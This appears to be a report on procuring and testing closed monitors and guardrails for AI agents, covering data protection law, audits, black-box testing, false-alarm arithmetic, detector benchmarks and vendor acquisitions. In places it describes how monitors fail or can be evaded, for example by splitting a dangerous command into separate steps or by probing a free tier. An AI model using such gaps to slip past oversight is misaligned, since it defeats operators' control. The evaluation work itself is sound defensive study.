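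Self-hosted installations may still send some data out. Langfuse's *Telemetry (self-hosted)* lists what each installation reports: the software version, the number of traces and other activity totals, and up to 30 email domains with the number of users at each. The reports don't include prompts or the traces themselves. Users of the free version can turn these reports off, but enterprise customers can't, because Langfuse uses them to check licences. Self-hosting customers need an enterprise licence for automatic retention limits and for masking on the server, so a strict security team may have to choose between those features and sending nothing out.

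Product documents are sometimes inconsistent. One Check Point page recommends a self-hosted dashboard, while another says the dashboard is not available to self-hosting customers. The pages may describe different dashboards, or one may be out of date. Because the documentation is undated, a buyer can't tell which, and should get the answer written into the contract.

### Using customers' records to improve detection

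A customer could benefit when a vendor learns from attacks on its other customers. If a criminal tries a new attack on 300 companies that use the same monitor, in random order, any given company has a 1 in 300 chance of being first. In the other 299 cases, the vendor could use records from earlier targets to protect that company, provided that it notices the attack and updates its models in time.

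Check Point has tens of millions of attack examples and adds about 100,000 a day. It lists its sources as public material, data from the developer community, its own testing team and published research. The list doesn't clearly include paying customers' prompts. The daily figure doesn't measure how many more attacks the monitor stops as a result, and many of the new examples may be close copies of old ones.

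The customer is concerned that the vendor now uses its records for a purpose other than the one it sent them for. Lund wrote about a parcel, and he probably doesn't expect a security company to train a model on his complaint. Removing his name may not be enough to hide his identity if the message mentions his street, his employer or an unusual purchase. The risk is higher when a false alarm puts an ordinary customer's message in the vendor's collection of attacks.

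Vendors differ in whether they use customers' data to improve their detection. Akamai, which protects websites, tells customers in *Responsible use of AI in App & API Protector and related solutions* that it may use data about attacks for this purpose. SafePrompt, a small start-up, is more explicit in its *Terms of Service* (2025). Free customers automatically contribute blocked prompts to a shared pool, and the prompts are anonymised after 24 hours. Paying customers can opt out. Datadog trained and tested its models on simulated attacks and anonymised traces from its own internal agents. This avoids using customers' records, but a retailer's refund fraud may look quite different from anything that happens inside Datadog.

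An October 2025 privacy notice from Lakera, which then ran the product that became AI Guardrails, allowed the company to use information about people to improve its services and for research on AI safety. It isn't clear whether this broad wording covered the prompts Lakera screened. Check Point's later promise not to train on personal data is clearer, but it excludes any data that the company's masking software doesn't recognise as personal.

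The company could reasonably compromise by contributing only confirmed attacks, after an employee removes the surrounding conversation. For 50 attacks a month, this would take about four hours at five minutes each. A company that shares nothing can still benefit from what others contribute, but if every customer did the same, the vendor would have to rely on public examples and its own tests.

### GDPR duties when a vendor handles the data

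The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers the example company if it has a base in the EU or sells to people there (Article 3). Under Article 4, the company is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the refund data, and the vendor is a "processor" because it handles the data on the company's behalf.

Article 28 requires the company to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees and to sign a contract with it. Under that contract, the vendor must:

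- use the data only on the company's documented instructions
- keep it confidential and secure
- get authorisation before bringing in a subcontractor, and pass on the same duties
- help the company answer people who ask to see or delete their data
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the company chooses
- provide evidence of compliance and allow audits.

These terms matter for two of the practices in the comparison. A vendor that uses prompts for its own purposes, without instructions from the company, counts as a controller for that use (Article 28(10)). It then needs its own legal basis, and the company needs one for handing over the data. A vendor that keeps flagged content for years after the contract ends must reconcile this with the duty to delete or return personal data. It might anonymise the content, but Palo Alto Networks gives no explanation in its data sheet.

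Replacing names with codes helps, but the law still applies to the data. The company holds the table that matches codes to people, so the codes are still personal data for the company. Under the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, they are personal data for the vendor only if it could realistically identify the people.

If data leaves the EU, Articles 44 to 49 also apply. Datadog runs every AI Guard check in the US, so an EU customer needs a legal route for the transfer, such as the European Commission's standard contractual clauses. Customers of vendors that store data in the EU may need one too, because access by support staff outside the EU can also be a transfer.

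The company keeps several duties under the GDPR whatever the vendor promises. It must have a lawful reason for the processing (Article 6), send no more data than necessary and keep it no longer than necessary (Article 5), and tell customers who receives their data (Article 13). If the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the company must assess the effects before it starts (Article 35).

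The company also has to report most personal data breaches to its regulator within 72 hours of learning of them, while the vendor only has to tell the company "without undue delay" (Article 33). Mixpanel, for example, took 16 days to give OpenAI the affected data. The contract should set a deadline, in hours, for the vendor to notify the company.

The company also has to prepare for deletion requests. If Lund asks it to erase his data and has a right to this under Article 17, it has to get his records removed from the monitor as well. Langfuse recommends attaching a user identifier to every trace so that staff can select and delete all of one person's traces. The data is usually gone within 15 minutes, but Langfuse sends no notification, so staff have to search again to confirm. If the company had removed every name without attaching a code instead, it could not find Lund's records.

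### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. A refund agent for lost parcels probably doesn't qualify, but an agent the same company used to screen job applicants probably would.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028.

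Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (usually the developer) and the deployer (the organisation using the system) to retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A company that builds its own hiring agent and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it and report serious incidents. A vendor's monitor can help those people, but the deployer is still responsible for appointing them.

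The default retention periods of 14 or 15 days are far shorter than six months. A company might argue that records held only by its vendor are not "under its control", but it would then have nothing to show a regulator or a rejected applicant. Exporting the records is safer. Langfuse also recommends exporting them, because it doesn't copy traces to a second region and could not recover them if it permanently lost its Irish one.

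The export can contain decision records with coded names instead of whole conversations. If each record takes 2 kilobytes, six months of records at a million calls a month take about 12 gigabytes. Full conversations at 50 kilobytes each would take 300 gigabytes and contain far more personal data. The smaller record may show which rule the monitor applied, but it may not always explain a disputed hiring decision, so the company may need full traces for a few kinds of action.

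If the monitor is part of a high-risk system, Article 25(4) may also require the system's provider and the monitor's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are generally exempt. A closed vendor that refuses to disclose anything about its rules could therefore be a poor fit for a hiring agent, even if it suits a refund agent.

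### Financial firms in the EU and the US

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It would cover a bank that put the same monitor around an agent that makes payments, but it doesn't cover the example company, which is a retailer. Under Article 28, the bank remains fully responsible for its legal duties when it uses an outside technology supplier, and it must keep a register of its contracts with such suppliers.

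Under Article 30, every contract must specify the countries where the supplier processes and stores data, and require the supplier to give notice before changing them. It must let the bank recover its data in an accessible format if the supplier fails or the contract ends. The supplier must also help during an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance.

DORA adds requirements if the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning broadly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or compliance. The bank then needs:

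- precise service levels
- unrestricted rights for itself, its auditors and its regulator to inspect the supplier
- a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running
- a documented exit plan that it has tested (Article 28(8)).

How the monitor is connected probably affects which group it belongs to. If payments stop whenever the monitor doesn't respond, it supports a critical function. If it only receives exported traces, payments continue without it, and the case that it supports a critical function is weaker unless the bank relies on those traces to meet a legal duty.

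Some published terms would not be enough for such a bank. It has to know about important subcontractors, so it would need the names of the model providers Datadog uses for its checks. To test its exit plan, it could disconnect the vendor for a day, run the agent on local rules and exported records, and see whether it can read those records without the vendor's dashboard.

US banking regulators have similar expectations, but they set them out in guidance, which doesn't have the force of law. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. It covers planning, due diligence (checking the supplier before signing), contract negotiation, continuing oversight and termination. The regulators expect more care for critical activities and say that outsourcing an activity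 doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility for it.

Their suggested contract topics include audit rights, the supplier's use of the bank's data, subcontractors and notice of incidents. They also accept that a small bank may have little bargaining power, in which case it should understand which protections it failed to get and decide whether it can accept the risk. A small bank that can't inspect a closed monitor could, for example, treat the monitor's output as advice and use its own fixed rules to make the final decision on payments.

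Evgeny Zaretskov, chief security officer of the software company SOFTSWISS, likewise says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that accountability "does not disappear because an organization used an AI agent". The organization chose the system and decided what it could do. By the same reasoning, an organization remains accountable when its monitor wrongly approves a payment.

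### What certificates and audit reports add

An audit is better evidence than a vendor's own description because someone outside the company has checked. The most common audit document in this market is a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent accountant tests whether a vendor's controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. Check Point, Langfuse and LangChain say they have completed Type II audits for their hosted services.

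Langfuse's hosted service is certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but neither that certificate nor Langfuse's SOC 2 report covers a copy that a customer runs itself. A customer that self-hosts for privacy has to provide its own backups, access controls and evidence.

Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Lakera Guard* describes a questionnaire with yes, no and not-applicable answers about security controls. The questionnaire is convenient for comparing suppliers, but completing it is weaker evidence than passing an audit.

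Buyers should read the SOC 2 report itself, which vendors usually share on request (Langfuse limits this to customers on certain paid plans). The report shows which products and dates it covers, whether the auditor tested privacy or only security, and which tests failed. It may exclude subcontractors such as the cloud provider. It also lists the controls that the auditor assumed customers would operate, such as removing former employees' accounts.

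Auditors often test a sample. If an auditor checks 25 deletion requests and finds that the vendor completed all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. This is useful evidence that a deletion process exists and mostly works, but it can't prove that the vendor deleted Lund's records. These audits also don't normally measure how many attacks a monitor catches, which requires separate tests of its verdicts.

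For critical functions, DORA's detailed rules (Delegated Regulation 2024/1773) allow banks to use certificates and other parties' audit reports, but not to rely on them alone over time. Banks can share the cost of an audit by commissioning it jointly. Smaller customers of the same vendor could do this too, if their contracts allow it.

A customer can check what a vendor's documents say about the data leaving the customer's machines without an auditor. Engineers can run a test copy of the refund agent with invented customers, record everything the adapter sends for a day, and compare it with the data sheet. They might find a full conversation where they expected two fields, or requests going to a US address when they had chosen EU storage. They should repeat the check after each adapter update, since a new version could send a field that the old one didn't.

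## Black-box tests of a closed monitor's decisions

An auditor can confirm that a vendor deletes records on time, but the customer still has to check whether the monitor's verdicts are right. With a closed monitor, the customer can only do this by sending it calls and looking at the verdicts it returns, which researchers call black-box testing.

Black-box tests can reveal details the vendor hasn't published, although verdicts alone can't answer every question. Suppose the monitor has a built-in refund limit that the example company doesn't know. The company sends a test refund of $500, then one of $750 if the monitor allows it or $250 if the monitor blocks it, and keeps halving the range that could contain the limit. Ten calls locate any limit between $0 and $1,000 to within a dollar.

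| What the company wants to know | Can verdicts answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor catch the attacks in our test set? | Yes | Nothing |
| How often does it flag harmless calls? | Yes, once staff have reviewed the alerts | Nothing |
| Would a different threshold suit us better? | No | Scores |
| Has the vendor changed something? | Often, with repeated tests | Version numbers |
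| Why did it block this refund? | Partly, by changing one field at a time | The rules, or a code for each rule |
| Did the vendor train on our test items? | Only indirectly | The training data |
| Could an attack that nobody has tried get through? | No | The rules and the model, and perhaps not even those |

Many detectors give each call a score and flag the call if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless calls. A customer who sees only "allow" or "block" instead of the score can't work out how a different threshold would change the results.

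Customers still need to check scores against their own data. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, trained their company's detector five times on different parts of the same data. The best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy hardly changed. A score of 0.6 may therefore mean something different after the detector is updated.

### How far the case for deeper access carries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument against relying on black-box tests. It compares black-box access to AI models with two stronger kinds. White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The paper's objections are about AI models, and they apply to monitors in varying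 degrees.

A model accepts so many possible inputs that black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. A test can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of tests can rule one out without further assumptions. This limit applies fully to a monitor that reads conversations, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. It matters less for a monitor that applies fixed rules to a few fields, such as amount and currency. The company can test those fairly thoroughly, although it might never think to test for an exemption covering orders from one country.

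Casper and colleagues also object that outsiders can't separately test the parts of a system, such as the filters around a model. A monitor sold as a separate product is such a filter, so the customer can test it alone, but can't separately test the parts inside it. If fixed rules handle most calls and a language model reviews the rest, the customer can't tell from a wrong "allow" which of them failed.

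They also warn that a developer who knows the test cases can fix the answers without fixing the underlying fault. The same is true of monitors, so a customer should keep its test items private.

Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly. White-box access to a monitor built on a language model would help an expert find more failures, but it wouldn't prove that none remain. Access is far more useful when the monitor runs on fixed rules, because an engineer can read them and could probably spot the country exemption in minutes.

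*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It says auditors can easily query an AI system many times, and the answers reflect how the system behaves in practice. A customer can use this access to estimate how often a monitor errs on ordinary traffic, because a random sample of calls represents the rest. The same method isn't enough for fraud, since a fraudster doesn't pick calls at random.

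### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000,000 monthly calls are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful calls and flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

The monitor then flags 95 harmful calls. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless calls, or 9,999. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alerts are for harmful calls.

| False alarm rate | False alerts a month | True alerts a month | Share of alerts that are true | Review time at 5 minutes each |
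|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% | 16 hours |

At 1%, reviewing the alerts would take more than five people working full time. If the monitor instead blocks calls automatically, it stops about 200 of the month's 20,000 refunds, nearly all of them requested by honest customers.

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely change this, because it adds only five true alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. Goehausen and Sousa tuned their detector to keep false alarms at or below 1% because, they say, operators who see more than that start to ignore or bypass the tool. For a company with a million calls a month, even a 1% rate produces more false alarms than people can review.

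Checking fewer calls also reduces false alerts. If all 100 harmful calls are refunds and the company monitors only refunds, it gets 95 true alerts and 199 false ones, so about a third are real. But the other 980,000 calls then go unchecked, so the monitor would miss a later attack that doesn't involve a refund.

### Missed calls

Staff can count false alarms by reviewing the alerts, but the five missed calls are somewhere among 989,906 that the monitor allowed.

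A sample with no wrongly allowed calls only sets an upper limit on the monitor's error rate. If the monitor wrongly allows a share *p* of calls, the chance of seeing *n* calls in a row without such an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/*n* for large samples. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies this to the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, which can't exclude a true failure rate of 25.9%.

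Suppose the company reviews 3,000 randomly chosen allowed calls, which takes 50 hours at one minute each, and finds no harm. The upper bound on the share of allowed calls that are harmful is then about 0.1%, or about 990 of the 989,906 allowed calls. The monitor could therefore be missing no harmful calls or ten times as many as it catches.

A larger sample isn't practical, because the company would have to review about 446,000 calls to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five missed calls.

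The company can learn more by choosing which decisions to review. If staff review 3,000 of the 20,000 refunds and find no harm, the same upper bound of 0.1% works out to about 20 harmful refunds that the monitor missed. The company can also start from chargebacks, complaints and unreturned stock, then check what the monitor decided at the time. This finds real misses, but only where somebody noticed the loss.

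### Detecting a silent update

The daily marker test can't show whether the vendor's model has become worse at recognising attacks. To check that, the company needs to send a fixed set of harmful and harmless calls at regular intervals, such as weekly. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) suggests that researchers test closed tools repeatedly in the same way.

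The company should use its own policy to decide which items are harmful. Taneja and Weber examined "skills", packages of instructions that people add to an agent, in a public store called ClawHub. They found 705 skills that three scanners and a reviewing model had all rated clean, but that told the agent to do something many organisations forbid, such as downloading a script and immediately running it. One publisher accounted for 506 of them. The scanners had checked whether a skill was malicious, not whether a particular company allows it. A refund monitor could likewise correctly judge that a request is honest and still allow a refund outside the 30-day return period.

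The test set also has to be large enough. Suppose detection falls from 95% to 90% after an update, and the company treats the tests from before and after the update as independent samples.

| Harmful items in each test | 95% interval around the observed fall of 5 points | Chance of detecting such a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | A rise of 2 points to a fall of 12 | 27% |
| 430 | A fall of 1.5 to 8.5 points | 80% |
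| 1,000 | A fall of 2.7 to 7.3 points | 99% |

With 1,000 items the fall is clear. With 100 it could easily be chance.

Because the company sends the same items each time, it can also compare verdicts item by item, which usually makes a small set more informative. If 5 of 100 items go from "block" to "allow" and none go the other way, a paired test suggests a shift toward "allow" but doesn't establish one, since a split at least this one-sided would have a probability of about 6% if changes in either direction were equally likely.

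It is easier to detect that a monitor has changed than to show that it has got worse. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same input, a single different verdict shows a change. A monitor that uses a language model may give different verdicts even when nothing has changed, so the company should run the test set several times in one day to learn how many verdicts normally differ. It should also keep its adapter version fixed, or it won't know whether the monitor or the adapter caused the difference.

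The harmless test items matter less because live traffic also reveals a rise in false alarms. Reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 harmless items, but the same rise would show up immediately in live traffic as 10,000 extra alerts a month.

Writing 1,000 harmful items by hand takes about 83 hours at five minutes each. Software can produce variations, but the company learns little more from fifty versions of one request than from a single version.

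The test set also stops being private once the company sends it, because the vendor receives every item and may store the ones it flags. The company could hold back 200 of the 1,000 items and send them only once or twice a year. If detection rises to 99% on the items sent weekly but stays at 93% on the reserve, the vendor has probably trained on the weekly items, and the company needs new ones.

### Independent comparisons

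As of summer 2024, Palit and Woods, at the University of Edinburgh, had found 13 products that filter a language model's inputs and outputs. Nine were closed, and most of those vendors didn't take part, so Palit and Woods could test only seven of the 13. They name no funder. Lakera gave them free access to Lakera Guard, now Check Point's AI Guardrails.

The test set had 500 prompts for four invented applications, 379 of them malicious. The test ran the prompts both with and without the application's own instructions. The results below are from the runs with the instructions, which a live agent would also include.

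| Tool | Malicious prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (closed) | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield (closed) | 48.0% | 7.4% |
| Calypso AI Moderator (closed) | 31.9% | 9.9% |
| LLM Guard (open) | 56.2% | 36.3% |
| Vigil (open) | 41.6% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked to judge each prompt | 98.9% | 85.9% |

GPT-3.5 had the highest overall accuracy (78.4%) even though it flagged most of the harmless prompts, because three quarters of the set was malicious. The false alarm rates are also imprecise, since only 121 prompts were harmless. Without the application's instructions, Lakera Guard flagged about seven of these (5.7%), which is compatible with a true rate between 3% and 12%.

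In *BELLS-O*, the largest recent comparison, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. They had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and none of them works for a vendor. They tested the systems on plainly harmful requests, prompt injections, and jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safety training.

| System | Test | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
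|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (open) | Plainly harmful requests | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard (closed) | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2, asked to judge each prompt | Jailbreaks | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Lakera Guard (closed) | Prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard (open) | Prompt injections | 92.1% | 0.3% |

The 81.9% false-alarm rate depends on how Waibl and colleagues define a harmless prompt. They count a harmless question wrapped in jailbreak language as harmless, so flagging it is a false alarm. A vendor could reasonably answer that customers want to know about anyone using such language. Few ordinary customers write this way, so the example company would not see 82% of its traffic flagged. One of the four jailbreak collections also uses hundreds of variations on a single harmless sentence to test for false alarms.

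PIGuard's result also needs a caveat, because one of the two prompt injection collections has been public since 2023. When Palit and Woods used the same collection as an extra test, the tools did better on it than on the researchers' own prompts, and they suspected that some vendors had trained on it.

An earlier study in the same series, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), reported that specialised products often caught almost none of the plainly harmful prompts and that general models such as GPT-4 did much better. By 2026 buyers could no longer rely on this result, because the best specialised systems matched the general models on such prompts and were about five times faster.

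The two studies used different test sets, so their figures for Lakera Guard, 71% and later over 95%, can't show that it improved. Lakera may have improved the detector or lowered its default threshold, or the later prompts may have been easier. Version numbers and scores would help to separate these explanations.

Neither study tested agents making tool calls or used real customer traffic. The studies are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the company still needs its own test set to make the final choice.

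### Vendors' own figures

Vendors don't always publish a false alarm rate beside their main score. According to Goehausen and Sousa, whose company competes with Lakera, Lakera omits this rate for three groups of attacks in one public collection. Without it, a buyer can't tell how many harmless calls the monitor would flag at the setting used for the main score.

Goehausen and Sousa report an F1 score of about 98.6% for their own detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public collections. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. They explain their method in unusual detail. For each comparison, they set their detector to the competitor's published false alarm rate where there is one, since a detector could otherwise appear better just by flagging more. They also admit that this procedure makes their own results look slightly better.

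However, F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are. By their own calculation, a detector that flagged everything would score 84.4% on this data, which implies that about 73% of the samples were attacks. In the example company's traffic, where 0.01% of calls are harmful, a detector that caught every harmful call but had a 1% false alarm rate would have an F1 of about 2%.

Even published rankings can come from a company that sells some of the ranked products. Waibl and colleagues point out that Guardrails AI, the company behind the Python library, publishes an index of 24 systems in which its own products lead most categories.

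It also matters whether the developers had seen the test. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reports 96.7% correct verdicts on 630 scenarios for an open-source monitor, but states that the rules had been patched first and that the scenarios don't count as unseen. For any headline figure, a buyer can ask the vendor who chose the test items, what share were attacks, what the false alarm rate was at the same setting, and whether anyone adjusted the product after seeing the items.

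### The case for secrecy

Vendors have a reason to keep some things secret. If a vendor publishes that its monitor flags the third refund to an address within 24 hours, a fraudster will stop at two refunds.

Taneja and Weber tested their own rule-based monitor on rewritten versions of dangerous commands and published the results. The monitor recognised every command wrapped inside another one, but none of the three that split "download and run" into separate steps. Anyone who reads the results can learn which form evades the monitor. They published them anyway so that they and others could measure progress, and because customers also need to know about the gap.

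Secrecy also protects a vendor's investment, since a competitor could copy its rules. Some companies also argue that inspection is unnecessary. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, a claim that Casper and colleagues quote and call unsubstantiated.

Hiding the rules doesn't stop an attacker who can test the monitor. Waibl and colleagues used Lakera Guard's free tier, and a fraudster could presumably sign up for it too. Testing there would help the fraudster get past the detection models that all customers share, but not past a refund limit that one company set.

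Secrecy is easiest to justify for exact thresholds and recently discovered attack patterns. It is hard to justify for version numbers, dates of changes and test results, because an attacker learns almost nothing from them.

### Disclosure short of publication

An outside expert could inspect the monitor under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this for AI models. Auditors could run their analysis through a remote interface that doesn't let them copy the model, or use a mock version to develop tests for the developer to run on the real one. They could also work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Financial auditing offers precedents for confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest.

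A customer with two agents couldn't afford an inspection alone, but several customers could share the cost, and some regulated firms already have a legal right to inspect. The results would go out of date quickly, especially if the vendor installs new detection models every day.

Reason codes take less effort. Yang's monitor returns the identifiers of the matching rules with each verdict. If the company sorts its 9,999 false alarms by code and finds that one rule caused 7,000 of them, it can ask the vendor to adjust that rule without reading it. The codes should be fixed and readable by software. Taneja and Weber's monitor returned only a sentence, so their scripts had to extract the category from the wording, and a rephrased message could have changed the results without anyone noticing.

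A code from a fixed rule records which rule matched. An explanation written by a language model is weaker evidence because, as Casper and colleagues note, such explanations often don't reflect how the model reached its decision.

With version notices, the company knows when to rerun its test set. Taneja and Weber found that their monitor's classifications changed only between releases, and three of these changes caused new false alarms. If a vendor updates daily, a version number in every decision record is more useful than a daily email.

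Replay means that the vendor runs an old call through the monitor again. If a customer disputes a refund after six months, the company can check whether the version in use at the time returns "allow" for that call. It could also run last month's calls through a new version before switching to it.

Replay works only if the monitor always decides the same way on the same input and the record contains all the information the monitor used, two of the assumptions listed by He and Yu. A monitor that relies on another company's language model may meet neither condition, especially once that company retires the model. The vendor also has to keep old versions of the monitor, and somebody has to keep the customer data from the original call.

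### What a signed decision record proves

Signed records protect the history of decisions against later changes. They usually work as follows.

1. The monitor writes the decision record.
2. It computes a hash of the record, which is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. It includes the hash of the previous record, so that the records form a chain. Changing one breaks every link after it.
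4. It signs the result with a secret key.

He and Yu's design puts only a hash of the surrounding information, including the system's state at the time, into the chain. The company can keep the data and later prove that it matches the hash, without putting any customer's name in the chain.

The protection a signed log gives depends on who holds the signing key. Taneja and Weber use a signature that is created and checked with the same key, which the organisation running the agent holds. This reveals tampering by anyone else, but the organisation could rewrite its own history. If only the vendor holds the key, the vendor could rewrite the whole chain of records and sign it again. The organisation can guard against this by saving the latest hash each day, because a rewritten chain would no longer match it. With a public-key signature, the vendor signs with a private key and anyone can check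 the result, so the vendor can't easily deny having issued a record.

A valid signature proves that the key holder recorded this content and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the verdict was right. If the monitor wrongly allows a fraudulent $180 refund, the signature on the "allow" record will still be valid. The signature also doesn't prove that the record describes what the agent did, since an adapter may have dropped a field before the monitor received the call. For this reason, Wang and colleagues' survey of agent traces treats how a record came about and how well it is protected as separate properties.

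Signed records are most useful in a dispute. If the vendor claims that its monitor blocked the refund and the company's adapter ignored the verdict, a signed "allow" proves that the monitor approved the refund.

### Running a second monitor in parallel

A second monitor can provide evidence about harmful calls the first one misses, without the first vendor's cooperation. Suppose the second monitor catches 80% of harmful calls, has a 1% false alarm rate, and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

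| Which monitor flags the call | Harmful calls | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 76 | 100 |
| Main monitor only | 19 | 9,899 |
| Second monitor only | 4 | 9,899 |
| Neither | 1 | 980,002 |

Staff should start with the calls that both monitors flag, because 43% of them are harmful, compared with 0.9% of all the main monitor's alerts. The calls that only the second monitor flags include four of the five harmful calls the main monitor missed. Staff would have to search about 9,900 alerts to find those four, but harmful calls are roughly 80 times more common among these alerts than among all the calls the main monitor allowed.

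The overlap also gives an estimate of the total number of harmful calls, using the same arithmetic biologists use to count fish in a lake. If staff review every alert and confirm 95 harmful calls from the main monitor and 80 from the second, with 76 in common, the estimated total is 95 × 80 ÷ 76 = 100, so the main monitor missed about five.

This estimate is too low if the two monitors tend to miss the same attacks. That is likely if their vendors trained them on the same public datasets, or if both rely on the same developer's language model. The company should choose a second monitor that works differently, such as one that uses fixed rules if the first is a trained detector.

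Different tools can disagree widely. Taneja and Weber cite measurements by OpenClaw, the project behind ClawHub, on 67,453 versions of skills. Any two of its three scanners agreed on at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged, and 81.9% of all flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. This suggests that a second tool adds many new alerts, but the figures don't show how many of them are correct.

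A second monitor needn't be expensive. At the rate Waibl and colleagues measured for PIGuard, checking a million short prompts would cost about $19, although full conversations would cost more. PIGuard detects only prompt injections, so it would miss a customer's lie about a parcel. It adds no supplier or delay if the company runs it on its own machines, using exported traces.

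## Adoption figures, acquisitions and the cost of changing vendor

A customer may want to replace a monitor if tests show that it misses too many attacks, or may have to if the vendor closes the product. Vendor lock-in means that switching takes enough money or work to keep a customer who would otherwise leave. For a safety monitor, most of the burden is redoing work that fits only one vendor's product, such as the customer's own rules and tests.

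### What adoption figures count

A buyer might hope that a widely used product is safer to depend on. For the example company, the useful figure would be how many companies run agents on two or more frameworks and have one outside product check all of them, but vendors usually publish figures that measure something else.

Promptfoo makes an open-source tool that developers use to attack and test AI applications before release. It is closely related to monitoring tools but doesn't watch live agents. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it and that 130,000 are active each month. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* gives a figure of more than 150,000 developers. The lower figure may be older or may count something different.

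The founders also report that teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies, rely on the tool. However, a company of 50,000 people would count even if only one team of three used it.

Package download counts are public, but they show how often a file is fetched rather than how many agents use it. If the example company rebuilds each of its two agents 20 times a day on a clean machine, it will download the vendor's adapter 1,200 times a month. A bank that keeps its own copy of the package might download it once and use it in a hundred agents. A customer that connects through a gateway may download nothing, because it only changes an address.

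Such numbers can differ widely. The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 involved more than 119,000 downloads, while the stolen data contained 2,488 corporate domains, though that archive may leave out some victims.

GitHub stars are even weaker evidence, because they work like bookmarks and people seldom remove them. WhyLabs closed its commercial hosted monitoring service in March 2025. In April 2026, Cankurt's *WhyLabs* still listed more than 2,700 stars for one of the company's open-source packages and more than 960 for another.

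Individual accounts can at least show what people used a product for. On the review site PeerSpot, one user describes using WhyLabs to track requests between several agents, along with their tool calls and guardrails, until the service closed. That use is directly relevant to this report, but one review can't show how common it was.

A survey could measure deployment directly. It would need to separate companies whose monitor can block a call from companies that only export traces, and record which frameworks the monitor covers. Otherwise, a company that traces one test agent would count the same as one that checks every payment.

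### Five purchases in eleven months

Between April 2025 and March 2026, larger companies announced purchases of at least five suppliers of AI testing or monitoring.

| Supplier | Buyer | Announced | Price | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Not announced; press estimates of $650–700 million | Became part of Prisma AIRS |
| Invariant Labs | Snyk | June 2025 | Not announced | Joined Snyk's tools for securing agents |
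| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million, disclosed by F5 | Became F5's AI guardrails |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | Not announced; press estimates of about $300 million | Lakera Guard became AI Guardrails |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Not announced | Open-source project continues; OpenAI planned to build the technology into its own platform |

OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for Promptfoo, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites a valuation of $119 million from PitchBook, a database of private companies, while Futurum Group gives $86 million. Both figures reflect what investors thought Promptfoo was worth when it last raised money, so OpenAI could have paid much more or less.

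A customer also can't predict its own next bill from the purchase price. Webster and D'Angelo promise continued service and support in their announcement, but they don't say for how long or at what price. A customer that wants a fixed term or price has to get it into its contract.

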